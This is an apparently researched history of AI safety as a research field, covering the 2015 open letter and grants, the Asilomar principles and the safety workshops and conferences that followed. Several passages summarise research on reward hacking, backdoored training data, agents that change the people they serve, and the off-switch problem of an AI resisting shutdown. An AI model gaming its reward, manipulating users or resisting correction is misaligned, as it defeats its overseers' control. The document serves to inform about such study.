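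Russell and colleagues argued that long-term research was justified if the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future was more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The Rutherford example is a good argument against confident dismissal, but the insurance comparison is weaker. A homeowner knows roughly what a policy will pay, whereas research on machines that nobody yet knows how to build may turn out to be useless when they arrive. Their case therefore required the research to be worthwhile as well as the risk to be real. It was stronger for near-term problems, where the results could be useful whether or not human-level AI ever appeared.

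Several of their categories had a longer history. They quoted Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning and presented their work as continuing the AAAI panel's. They also reprinted the panel's sceptical passage on an intelligence explosion, including its call for more research. The panel had made that call in a few sentences, and six years later researchers had a list of open problems, with references, from which a doctoral student could choose a thesis topic.

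### How many people signed

Reported totals for the letter's signatures differ because people kept signing it. It had just over 70 on 11 January 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, one of the earliest press reports, gave more than 1,000. The Future of Humanity Institute counted more than 5,000 shortly after Musk announced his donation. When AAAI printed the letter in the Winter 2015 issue of its *AI Magazine*, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the total at nearly 7,000. Russell and colleagues gave a figure of over 8,000 in the version of their document dated 2016. The counter on the letter's web page had reached 11,251 by September 2026.

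Most of the letter's signatories should not count as AI researchers. The editor of AAAI's magazine noted that they included journalists, artists, film-makers and chief executives. The first 70 or so are better evidence of opinion in the field, because they included the president of AAAI, a research director at Microsoft and several senior people at Google. However, the organisers had chosen whom to approach, so these early signatories were not a random sample. AAAI printed both the letter and the research document in its magazine, which is another sign that the subject had become respectable.

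### Musk's money and the first grants

On 15 January, four days after Galef announced the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. Most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as law and economics (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme*, 2015). Applications opened a week later (Galef, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015).

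In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) credits the letter with prompting Musk's donation. Musk said at the time: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". His statement and the short interval between the letter and the donation are strong evidence that the letter mattered. But Musk needed little persuading that the risk was real, since he had spoken at the conference, advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and warned publicly about AI in 2014. The letter could still give him evidence that respected researchers would do the work if somebody paid for it.

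Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the institute named 37 winners to share about $7 million over up to three years. Up to $6 million of this could come from Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had recently made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas later looked most promising.

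The largest grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy run by Oxford and Cambridge. Four grants for conferences and education ranged from $69,000 to $180,000. That left roughly $5 million for some 32 research projects, or about $160,000 each, which might pay for a doctoral student or two but not for a laboratory.

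One project, by Owain Evans, then finishing a doctorate at MIT, aimed to fix a flaw in inverse reinforcement learning. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best means to their ends, so a program observing somebody procrastinate might infer that they did not care about finishing the job. Evans proposed to include human error and impulsiveness in the model. Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, would study systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked, which might be nearly as safe as constant supervision and take much less of the operator's time. Dietterich turned to "unknown unknowns", or aspects of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. His system would rule out unsafe actions before maximising anything, and ask people for help with situations it could not handle.

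Others worked on more immediate problems. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon would make AI systems explain their decisions, and Heather Roff would study human control of weapons. Seth Baum, by contrast, planned to use fault trees, an engineering method for tracing how failures combine, to map the ways people might build superintelligence. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed to model how much money should go to long-term work, a question the insurance argument had not addressed. People are better at solving problems that are close at hand, he noted, and others can take up distant problems later, but work on near-term problems has to happen soon or not at all.

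At least ten of the winners had been on the attendee list in Puerto Rico, including Russell, Rossi, Bostrom and Dietterich. This overlap was probably unavoidable in such a small field. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final review meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality without favouring either university researchers or existing safety groups. But it criticised the tight schedule, the confusing rules on overheads, and the institute's advice to finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this partly explained why deep learning, which was driving much of the progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners. The institute's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, so the criticisms are unlikely to be exaggerated.

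Open Philanthropy called the programme the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also acknowledged that the research might contribute nothing useful, and that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere. The grants lasted up to three years, too short a time to give the subject a permanent institution, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, in 2024. But the money let academics work on safety without giving up the rest of their careers, and some of them soon wrote the paper that made the subject familiar to people who built machine-learning systems.

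### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy assess the grant applications the year before. Two of the co-authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had both been in Puerto Rico and won grants, and the institute funded part of Christiano's work on the paper.

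They concentrated on accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They explained each problem with a robot whose job is to clean an office:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess should not simply close its eyes.
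- Scalable oversight: it should learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost telephones without asking a person every time.
- Safe exploration: it may try out new ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: it should notice when habits learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Little of this was new in principle. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraint would cover the vase, and the robot that closes its eyes makes the same mistake as the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. Amodei, Olah and colleagues' contribution was to connect these problems to the learning methods other researchers used every day, and to propose experiments a small team could run. They traced side effects and reward hacking to a badly chosen objective, and the need for scalable oversight to an objective that is impractical to check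 often. The last two problems can arise even with the right objective, because a system learns from limited or unrepresentative experience.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. This extended the 2015 open letter's approach to technical work, since a researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still want a robot that did not break things. But it gave less emphasis to resistance to being switched off, which was the central example in Omohundro's argument and an explicit part of the 2015 priorities but was not one of the paper's five problems.

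### The White House takes an interest

A week later, on 27–28 June, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop in Pittsburgh on safety and control for AI. It was one of five public workshops on AI that the office co-hosted that year. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, had announced the series in May. Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel eight years earlier, gave a talk on safety on the first day.

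In October the administration published its conclusions as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and used the cleaning robot to explain safety research. It described the main difficulty as moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where unpredictable things happen. It urged AI researchers to learn from engineers who build aircraft, power plants and bridges, and recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering.

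A companion plan for federal research made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. That strategy included research on long-term safety and on systems that modify themselves, so even the more speculative part of the 2015 agenda was now in a government document.

Officials did not accept the whole case, however. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible near-term measures were much the same whether or not the fears were justified. There is good evidence that researchers influenced what the report said on technical safety, since the paper's examples reappeared in it within four months. The workshop's effect is harder to separate from the paper's, because the same small group was discussing both. The report's recommendations did not bind any company, and the administration that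 made them had three months left in office.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009 and the biologists in 1975. More than 100 people attended. The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for the technology, and to write it down if they did.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers of the Asilomar meeting drew up its AI principles. They read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how people should manage it, and merged those that overlapped. They sent the result to attendees before the meeting and revised it heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes wrote rival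 versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers asked all the attendees how far they supported each version, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

This procedure gave the list credibility, but it made specific and contested ideas unlikely to be included, because any proposal that more than a tenth of the room disliked was dropped. The 90% also refers only to people the institute had invited, so it measures agreement at the conference and is a much weaker guide to opinion in the wider field.

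The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains five principles on research, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Many are broad statements that few people would reject, such as that AI should benefit as many people as possible. Others go well beyond the 2015 letter. The signatories opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which AI researchers had addressed in a separate letter in 2015. They called on development teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. They also wrote openly of "catastrophic or existential risks", and wanted strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly.

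Careful wording again helped people with different beliefs to agree. The principle on catastrophic risks requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", so somebody who fears extinction can read it as requiring an enormous effort, and somebody who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept it and do almost nothing.

Weld signed but complained about the principle that researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. As a scientist he agreed with it, but he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people, than about a system deciding to do so by itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also endorsed the principle, argued that safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers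 do. They should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, he said, because they would lose little by being wrong. Weld would presumably reply that attention is limited and the worst case can distract researchers from likelier ones.

By one count, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people eventually signed, up from 1,200 and 2,342 in an earlier count. The signatories included Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Russell and Amodei, some of whom ran, or would later run, some of the most important AI laboratories.

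Critics doubted that the Asilomar principles would change what AI laboratories did. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 sets of guidelines, including these, and objected that such documents have no means of enforcement and that breaking them usually has no consequences. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. Doctors also have ethical principles, but they owe legal duties to their patients and can lose their licences. AI developers had no equivalent profession, and their employers' interests could easily differ from the public's.

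One experiment gives this doubt some support. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas from their line of work, and found that telling them to consider the ACM's code of ethics made no significant difference to their answers. The experiment tested a different code and only a brief reminder of it, so it does not rule out a slower effect through training or social pressure, but it suggests that publishing a list is unlikely to be enough.

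The institute had presented the principles as a guide to its own work and the start of a discussion, and it published interviews with 15 researchers about them, including Weld's objections. Those aims reasonably explain why the list did not work like a law. They are a weaker defence of a principle such as the one against cutting corners, because the signatories never said what would count as a breach or who would decide. In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles, but the resolution also placed no duty on any developer.

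## How did safety get a regular place at the main AI conferences?

Workshops at the main conferences gave researchers somewhere to publish work on safety, which the open letter of 2015 and the Asilomar principles had not. Two of these workshops, SafeAI and AISafety, lasted long enough to count as series. SafeAI started at AAAI in January 2019, and AISafety started at IJCAI that August. SafeAI seems to have ended in 2023, and AISafety was small when it met in 2024. By then AAAI had a special track on safety, newer workshops had appeared elsewhere, and NeurIPS had tried requiring every author to write about possible harm.

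### How a workshop becomes a series

Any AI researcher can propose a workshop to IJCAI. For its 2026 conference in Bremen, IJCAI asked applicants for a call for papers, a draft schedule, an estimate of the audience, a provisional list of reviewers, and the CVs of two to four organisers, preferably from different institutions. IJCAI finds the room and publicises the workshops as a group. The organisers do nearly everything else, from building a website to choosing papers. Attendees pay a separate fee, and IJCAI can cancel a workshop if attendance is too low to cover its running costs.

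IJCAI asks the organisers of a returning workshop how many papers they previously received and accepted, and roughly how many people attended. It considers past attendance when choosing workshops, so a popular workshop has an advantage the next year. But NeurIPS gives existing series no preference. IJCAI may also ask the proposers of similar workshops to merge.

A workshop series also needs people to take over from its founders and a reason for authors to submit good work. SafeAI and AISafety both published their papers through CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings, which gave authors a citable publication. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019), the first SafeAI volume, was online a week before the meeting.

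| Year | SafeAI, at AAAI | AISafety, at IJCAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Honolulu: 22 papers | Macao: 20 papers |
| 2020 | New York | Online, in January 2021 |
| 2021 | Online: 44 submissions, 25 accepted | Online |
| 2022 | Fourth edition | Vienna |
| 2023 | Washington: 48 submissions, 28 accepted | Macao, jointly with Safe RL |
| 2024 | – | Jeju: 11 submissions, 8 accepted |

### SafeAI at AAAI

Four people signed the call for papers for the first SafeAI: Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute; Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool; José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, whose Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-organised the event. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, joined them as an editor of the proceedings.

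SafeAI's organisers wanted to combine safety engineering with longer-term concerns. In their *Call for Contributions*, they invited papers on certification, liability and the monitoring of running systems, as well as corrigibility and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their topics included negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift, four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The similar wording, two years after that paper, is good evidence that the organisers took part of their vocabulary from it.

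The 22 papers were as varied as the call for papers. Judging by their titles, four concerned AGI, alignment or interrupting a running system, and another four concerned vehicles. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison addressed the off-switch problem, in which a machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions because it earns nothing while a person is in control. They proposed switching the machine's inputs to a simulated world during an interruption, so that it could keep earning rewards and would have no reason to resist. Peter Eckersley argued that an AGI should not have a single fixed utility function. He drew on impossibility theorems in ethics, which show that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain attractive moral conditions all at once, so any such function would violate at least one of them.

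The best-paper award went to an IBM team's work on a more immediate problem, backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by slipping doctored examples into a system's training data, so that the system behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. The team grouped training examples by the activity they produced inside the network, which separated the doctored ones from the rest. Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a keynote on assured autonomy, and Francesca Rossi gave one on AI with ethical limits.

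CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) says that regular workshops like SafeAI make safety part of the wider field and give good safety research a place to appear. SafeAI reached engineers whom the Puerto Rico conference had mostly missed. Reviewers for the fifth edition, in February 2023, included people from Airbus, Audi, BMW, NVIDIA and NASA, along with Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) records a panel on AGI and alignment with Russell and Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a general-AI institute in Beijing, as well as a talk on driverless regional trains.

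The papers that year dealt less with loss of control than the panel did. At least nine of the 28 were about adversarial inputs, backdoors or poisoned data. Only two had titles about rewards and how a system learns them, the part of alignment closest to Russell's own work, and he co-wrote one of those. The papers are a better guide than the panel to what researchers at AAAI were working on, because organisers can invite any speaker they like but can accept only the papers that researchers submit.

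The committee had also changed. Of the original organisers named in the call for papers, only Huang and Hernández-Orallo remained. Espinoza had become a reviewer, and Gabriel Pedroza, his former colleague at CEA LIST, was now the first organiser listed. SafeAI had survived a change of leadership, which is a good sign that a workshop no longer depends on its founders.

### AISafety at IJCAI

AISafety had many of the same organisers and was initially more concerned with long-term questions. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists eight editors, including Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Freddy Lécué of Thales, a defence and aerospace company. CSER sponsored the meeting. At least six of the 20 papers listed in *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, are about value alignment,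 side effects, AGI safety or machines that tamper with their own rewards.

In one of them, Krakovna, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and now worked at DeepMind, proposed with three colleagues a general penalty for side effects. Their agent loses reward when its actions make it harder to reach situations that would have stayed within reach if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase is penalized because no later action can restore it. Weld and Etzioni's agents had needed somebody to list everything worth protecting, but with this penalty no list was needed. The proposal left open how to measure reachability in a setting as complicated as an office, where an agent cannot list every possible situation.

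The same meeting had a session on driverless vehicles, and John McDermid, a safety engineer from the University of York, gave the invited talk on assuring the safety of autonomous systems. He joined the committee the following year.

The organisers of the two series also tried to agree on what their subject included. They met at IJCAI in 2019, and again at Bloomberg's offices the day before SafeAI 2020, to plan an interactive map of AI safety for researchers, engineers and regulators. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *AI Safety Landscape*, record a debate about whether the map should include AGI. Participants' argument for including it was that many AGI problems, such as value alignment, have counterparts in existing systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical and that some of its problems would not appear in practice until much more powerful systems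 existed, so engineers and regulators might have little use for them in the near term.

The objection was reasonable for a reference work meant for people building or approving products. But a map drawn for those readers would leave out problems that did not yet concern any actual product, including most of what had worried Omohundro. The participants also disagreed about whether ethics needed its own category, and noticed that the draft had no place for policy and governance. People from more than a dozen organisations offered to help, and the organisers planned to publish a specification within a couple of months.

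### What happened after 2023

In 2023 AISafety joined with Safe RL, a workshop on safety in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Safe RL's *AI Safety* explains that both committees expected a combined programme to be more compelling. Each committee kept its own members, deadlines and reviewing criteria, but they shared a schedule and the option of publishing with CEUR-WS.

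A year later, in Jeju, South Korea, AISafety received 11 submissions and accepted eight. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a question about protecting generative AI and language models to its usual list of questions. Two papers dealt with recognising machine-written or unfamiliar text. The rest covered subjects such as driverless cars, privacy and errors in computer hardware, and none had a title about alignment or loss of control. AISafety had kept more of its founders than SafeAI, with five of the eight founding editors still on the committee, but it attracted fewer papers.

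AISafety does not appear among the 40 workshops that IJCAI lists for August 2026, although the numbering skips one entry. Four of the listed workshops have "safe" or "safety" in their titles. They cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), robots, generative models and AI-generated content. Two are billed as a first or second edition. The conference also held its public panel on safe agents, which Rossi helped organise. IJCAI therefore still covered safety, but mostly through new groups with narrower subjects.

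SafeAI is less well documented, but its 2023 edition was very probably the last. In October 2024 the series website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still displayed deadlines from November 2022. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, does not include SafeAI among that year's 49 workshops.

A workshop called Safe AI, separate from the AAAI series, took place in July 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in Rio de Janeiro. UAI's *Workshops* (2025) calls it the "1st Workshop on Safe AI" and names two organisers, Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology and Stiven Schwanz Dias of the aircraft-maker Embraer, neither of whom had been on the AAAI series' committee. They published no formal proceedings, and their programme ranged from a talk on security standards to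 a paper on recognising hand-drawn cattle brands. Pechenizkiy and a mostly new committee ran a second edition in Amsterdam in August 2026. For that edition, SafeAI (2026) focused on agents and asked for work on reward hacking, oversight and systems that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions.

The older series may have declined because of competition. AAAI's special track on safe and robust AI began at the same conference as the last SafeAI and offered authors a full publication. At AAAI 2025 they could also choose a workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety, where Peter Mattson of MLCommons, an industry consortium, argued for standard safety benchmarks. Another workshop, on alignment, morality and law, used a name that AIGOV had used at IJCAI a year earlier. A third was called "Post-Singularity Symbiosis: Preparing for a World with Superintelligence". In 2009 an AAAI panel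 had wanted to reassure the public about the singularity. By 2025 the subject no longer disqualified a proposal, though accepting one workshop does not mean that AAAI had changed its view.

### Workshops at the machine-learning conferences

Researchers increasingly discussed alignment at the conferences where people presented the most capable systems. In June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, ICML hosted a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, helped organise the workshop. It was about systems that meet conditions unlike those in their training data, which most people in machine learning already accepted as a real problem.

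ICLR's SafeML workshop of May 2019 is the best documented of the workshops. Krakovna (2019) says in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers sorted all the work into three areas: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does). They put fairness under specification with reward hacking, and privacy under assurance with the ability to interrupt a system, so nobody had to choose between present and future problems.

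About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, five were on long-term safety and 14 were on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system. Krakovna attributes the imbalance to the submissions, since half of those on near-term problems were about adversarial examples.

The long-term papers show how far the subject had come since Omohundro's talk, because several of them reported experiments:

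- David Krueger and colleagues studied systems that make their task easier by changing the people they serve. A household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, when the answer is more predictable. They produced this kind of behaviour in experiments and found a way to avoid it.
- Ryan Carey altered three standard test environments so that the reward an agent saw differed from the one its designers wanted. An agent that picked at random from a set of good actions, and did not always take the highest-scoring one, avoided exploiting the difference.
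- Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few simple worlds and tested how well they avoided disasters in new ones. Combining several models helped, as did a separate program that blocked dangerous actions.
- Vanessa Kosoy described an algorithm that avoids irreversible mistakes by handing some decisions to an adviser.
- Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy their services.

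The panellists agreed that better ways to interpret what a network is doing would help with every safety problem. They also saw a link between robustness and alignment, since a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. But they warned that similar problems may need different solutions, and that a fix for today's systems may not generalize to more capable ones. This warning was a serious problem for the strategy of 2015 and 2016, which had relied on near-term work to make progress on long-term problems.

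The organisers of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022 tried to influence what researchers wrote about. Besides prizes for the best papers, they offered money to authors who analysed how their work might reduce catastrophic risks. The offer was a cheap way to get specialists in robustness to think about loss of control, though writing an analysis for prize money is weak evidence of lasting interest.

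Some organisers held events without a conference's approval. The *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) brought together 129 participants on 21 July, just before ICML opened in the same city, to hear speakers such as Russell and Jan Leike. The programme included interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. AISafety met in Jeju two weeks later with its eight papers. The contrast suggests that interest in alignment had moved away from IJCAI rather than faded, although the formats differed, with Vienna relying on invited speakers and short talks.

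### The rule that reached every author

NeurIPS's 2020 broader impact requirement was easy to satisfy. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences for society, and NeurIPS said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

Ethics review had more force but applied to very few papers. The programme chairs sent 13 of the 9,467 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. They sent only papers that had strong technical scores as well as an ethical concern, so these figures are a poor guide to how many submissions raised ethical problems.

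*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of the statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were, how certain they sounded, and whether they discussed harms or only benefits. Common subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors need an incentive to take the exercise seriously, clear guidance on what to write, and open discussion of the results.

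All three were hard to provide in 2020. Machine-learning researchers have no particular training in predicting social effects, and an author who described a serious danger might expect a sceptical reviewer to hold it against the paper, so a short, bland statement was the safest choice. But even a bland statement took time to write, and some authors may have noticed a problem they would otherwise have missed. We can't tell from the published statements how often that happened.

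In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects, and also covers data, code and experiments. The checklist is easier to complete and check, but it produces much less text, which makes it harder to tell whether authors have thought about the answer. NeurIPS has kept ethics review, and reviewers can now apply its Code of Ethics.

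### A track with its own proceedings

AAAI went further by accepting safety as a category of research in its main programme. For 2024, it widened the special track to "Safe, Robust and Responsible Artificial Intelligence". CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, described the track's subject as the theory and practice of safety and robustness, and adherence to responsible AI principles. CeRAI also mentioned the recent growth of generative AI and warned that weaknesses in current systems could lead to catastrophic failures. The track's papers filled a separate issue of the proceedings, *38th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence 2024. Proceedings. No.19* (Wooldridge, 2024).

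A hiring committee will probably value a paper in the conference proceedings more than one in a SafeAI volume, but the organisers of the field's safety meetings lost some control of the subject. The track was later renamed "AI Alignment", which brought it closer to the long-term concerns but made it less clear whether work on trains and chest X-rays, which SafeAI had included, still belonged.

### How much AI research is about safety?

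*AI Safety: State of the Field through Quantitative Lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) used bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and found a significant increase in safety research from 2015. It identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic and found a severe lack of work on concrete policies. The increase coincided with the Puerto Rico conference and its grants, but it means little by itself, because the boom in deep learning in the same period would have raised the number of papers on almost any topic in AI.

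The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a larger count in 2024. It used software to classify articles by their titles and abstracts, and found about 30,000 on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. Software can classify far more papers than a person can read, but the count depends on how its designers define safety, and it may miss relevant papers whose abstracts use other terms.

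Conference programmes give a more recent but much cruder indication. Of the 49 workshops at AAAI 2025, one (also 2%) had "safety" in its title. Adding those on alignment and superintelligence makes three, or 6%. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would also include work on privacy and misinformation, bringing the total to at least seven, or 14%. At IJCAI 2026, four of the 40 listed workshops, or 10%, had "safe" or "safety" in their titles. Adding those on trustworthy AI, explanation, transparency, values and medical ethics raises the share to 25%. These are shares of workshops, not papers, so a workshop with eight papers counts as much as one with eighty.

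The definition of safety can matter even more within a single workshop. All 35 papers at SafeML were about safety as its organisers understood it, but only five were about long-term safety and value alignment.

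## Why do safety and ethics have conferences of their own?

Two conferences about the effects of AI on people met for the first time in February 2018. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) followed three years of workshops at AAAI. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, first called FAT* and now FAccT, grew out of workshops at NeurIPS and elsewhere. The founders of both wanted papers and reviews from lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, who had little reason to attend a technical AI conference. Researchers who feared losing control of AI took part in AIES from the start. Since 2023 they have also had a growing number of safety meetings, many of them invitation-only.

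### From the AAAI workshops to AIES

AAAI's first workshop on AI and ethics took place in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, two weeks after the Future of Life Institute announced its open letter. Contributors had presumably finished their papers before the announcement, so the letter is unlikely to have prompted them. dblp's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics 2015* (2015) lists 14 papers, and judging by their titles, at least five concerned how to control an advanced system or give it the right goals. One of these, "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two others, was about the off-switch problem. Other papers covered the future of work and whether a machine may lie to persuade someone. A speaker's account in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015) describes an attempt to bring together people who asked how society could use AI ethically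 and people who wanted to make a machine behave ethically.

At the second workshop, in Phoenix in February 2016, recipients of the Musk grants filled much of the afternoon with a dozen or so short talks, which Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute had arranged (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016, *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*). The morning's topics included a taxonomy of paths to dangerous AI, an argument that the singularity might never happen, and "quantilizers", the kind of randomly choosing agent that Ryan Carey tested for SafeML three years later.

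Researchers also made some progress on the off-switch problem during these meetings. The February 2017 programme for AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* includes a talk by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell called "The Off Switch". Their group had found a way to give a robot a reason to accept being switched off, based on its uncertainty about what people want.

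Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth U to its owner, where U is negative if the action does harm. The robot knows only how likely each value of U is. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the owner allows the action only when U is positive, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than either alternative. The robot therefore loses nothing by leaving the switch alone, and gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

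This works only if the owner is a good judge and the robot is uncertain about the right things. In a paper at the first AIES, Carey described how it can fail. If the designers incorrectly specify the goals that the robot considers possible, the robot may become sure of a wrong one. An order to shut down then gives it no useful information, so it no longer has a reason to obey.

ACM's special interest group on AI announced AIES in September 2017. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) invited papers on value alignment, human-level AI, controlling AI, fairness and AI's impact on the workforce. It did not mention the AAAI workshops, but the overlap in people is good evidence that AIES grew out of them. Four of the six organisers of the 2017 workshop joined the AIES programme committee, and Sven Koenig, one of the editors named in dblp's *AI, Ethics, and Society 2016* (2016), joined the steering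 committee.

The New Orleans conference sold out, with over 300 people registered, as Kuipers and Mattei report in AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018). The programme, AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists six sponsors: the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind's ethics unit, IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to human survival. The conference had separate chairs for AI, law, philosophy and jobs. Huw Price, the philosophy chair, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jason Furman, the jobs chair, had been President Obama's chief economic adviser.

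The conference covered both value alignment and job losses. Furman sat on the opening panel, subtitled "Discussing the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", and chaired the sessions on value alignment and on bias the next morning. On the last day he responded to a lecture by Richard Freeman, a Harvard economist, who wanted policies to spread the ownership of AI and robots so that billions of people could benefit from them. The session on value alignment had less to do with superhuman intelligence than the opening panel. Of its four papers, only Carey's had a title about a system that resists correction. The others dealt with choosing norms, combining preferences with ethical principles, and teaching a robot to move among people in a socially acceptable way.

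Kuipers and Mattei found the AIES conference inspiring, though they said its papers often had little connection to each other. It reminded Kuipers of his first IJCAI in 1973, when AI itself was in a similar state. AIES gave people with different worries a chance to learn from each other, but it did not give them a common research problem.

AIES has since become independent of AAAI's main conference. AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025) records that submissions rose from 162 in 2018 to 748 in 2025, and acceptances from 61 to 238. Most of the growth came after 2023, when authors submitted only 237 papers. The first three volumes of the 2025 proceedings listed by AAAI (2025) total nearly 3,000 pages.

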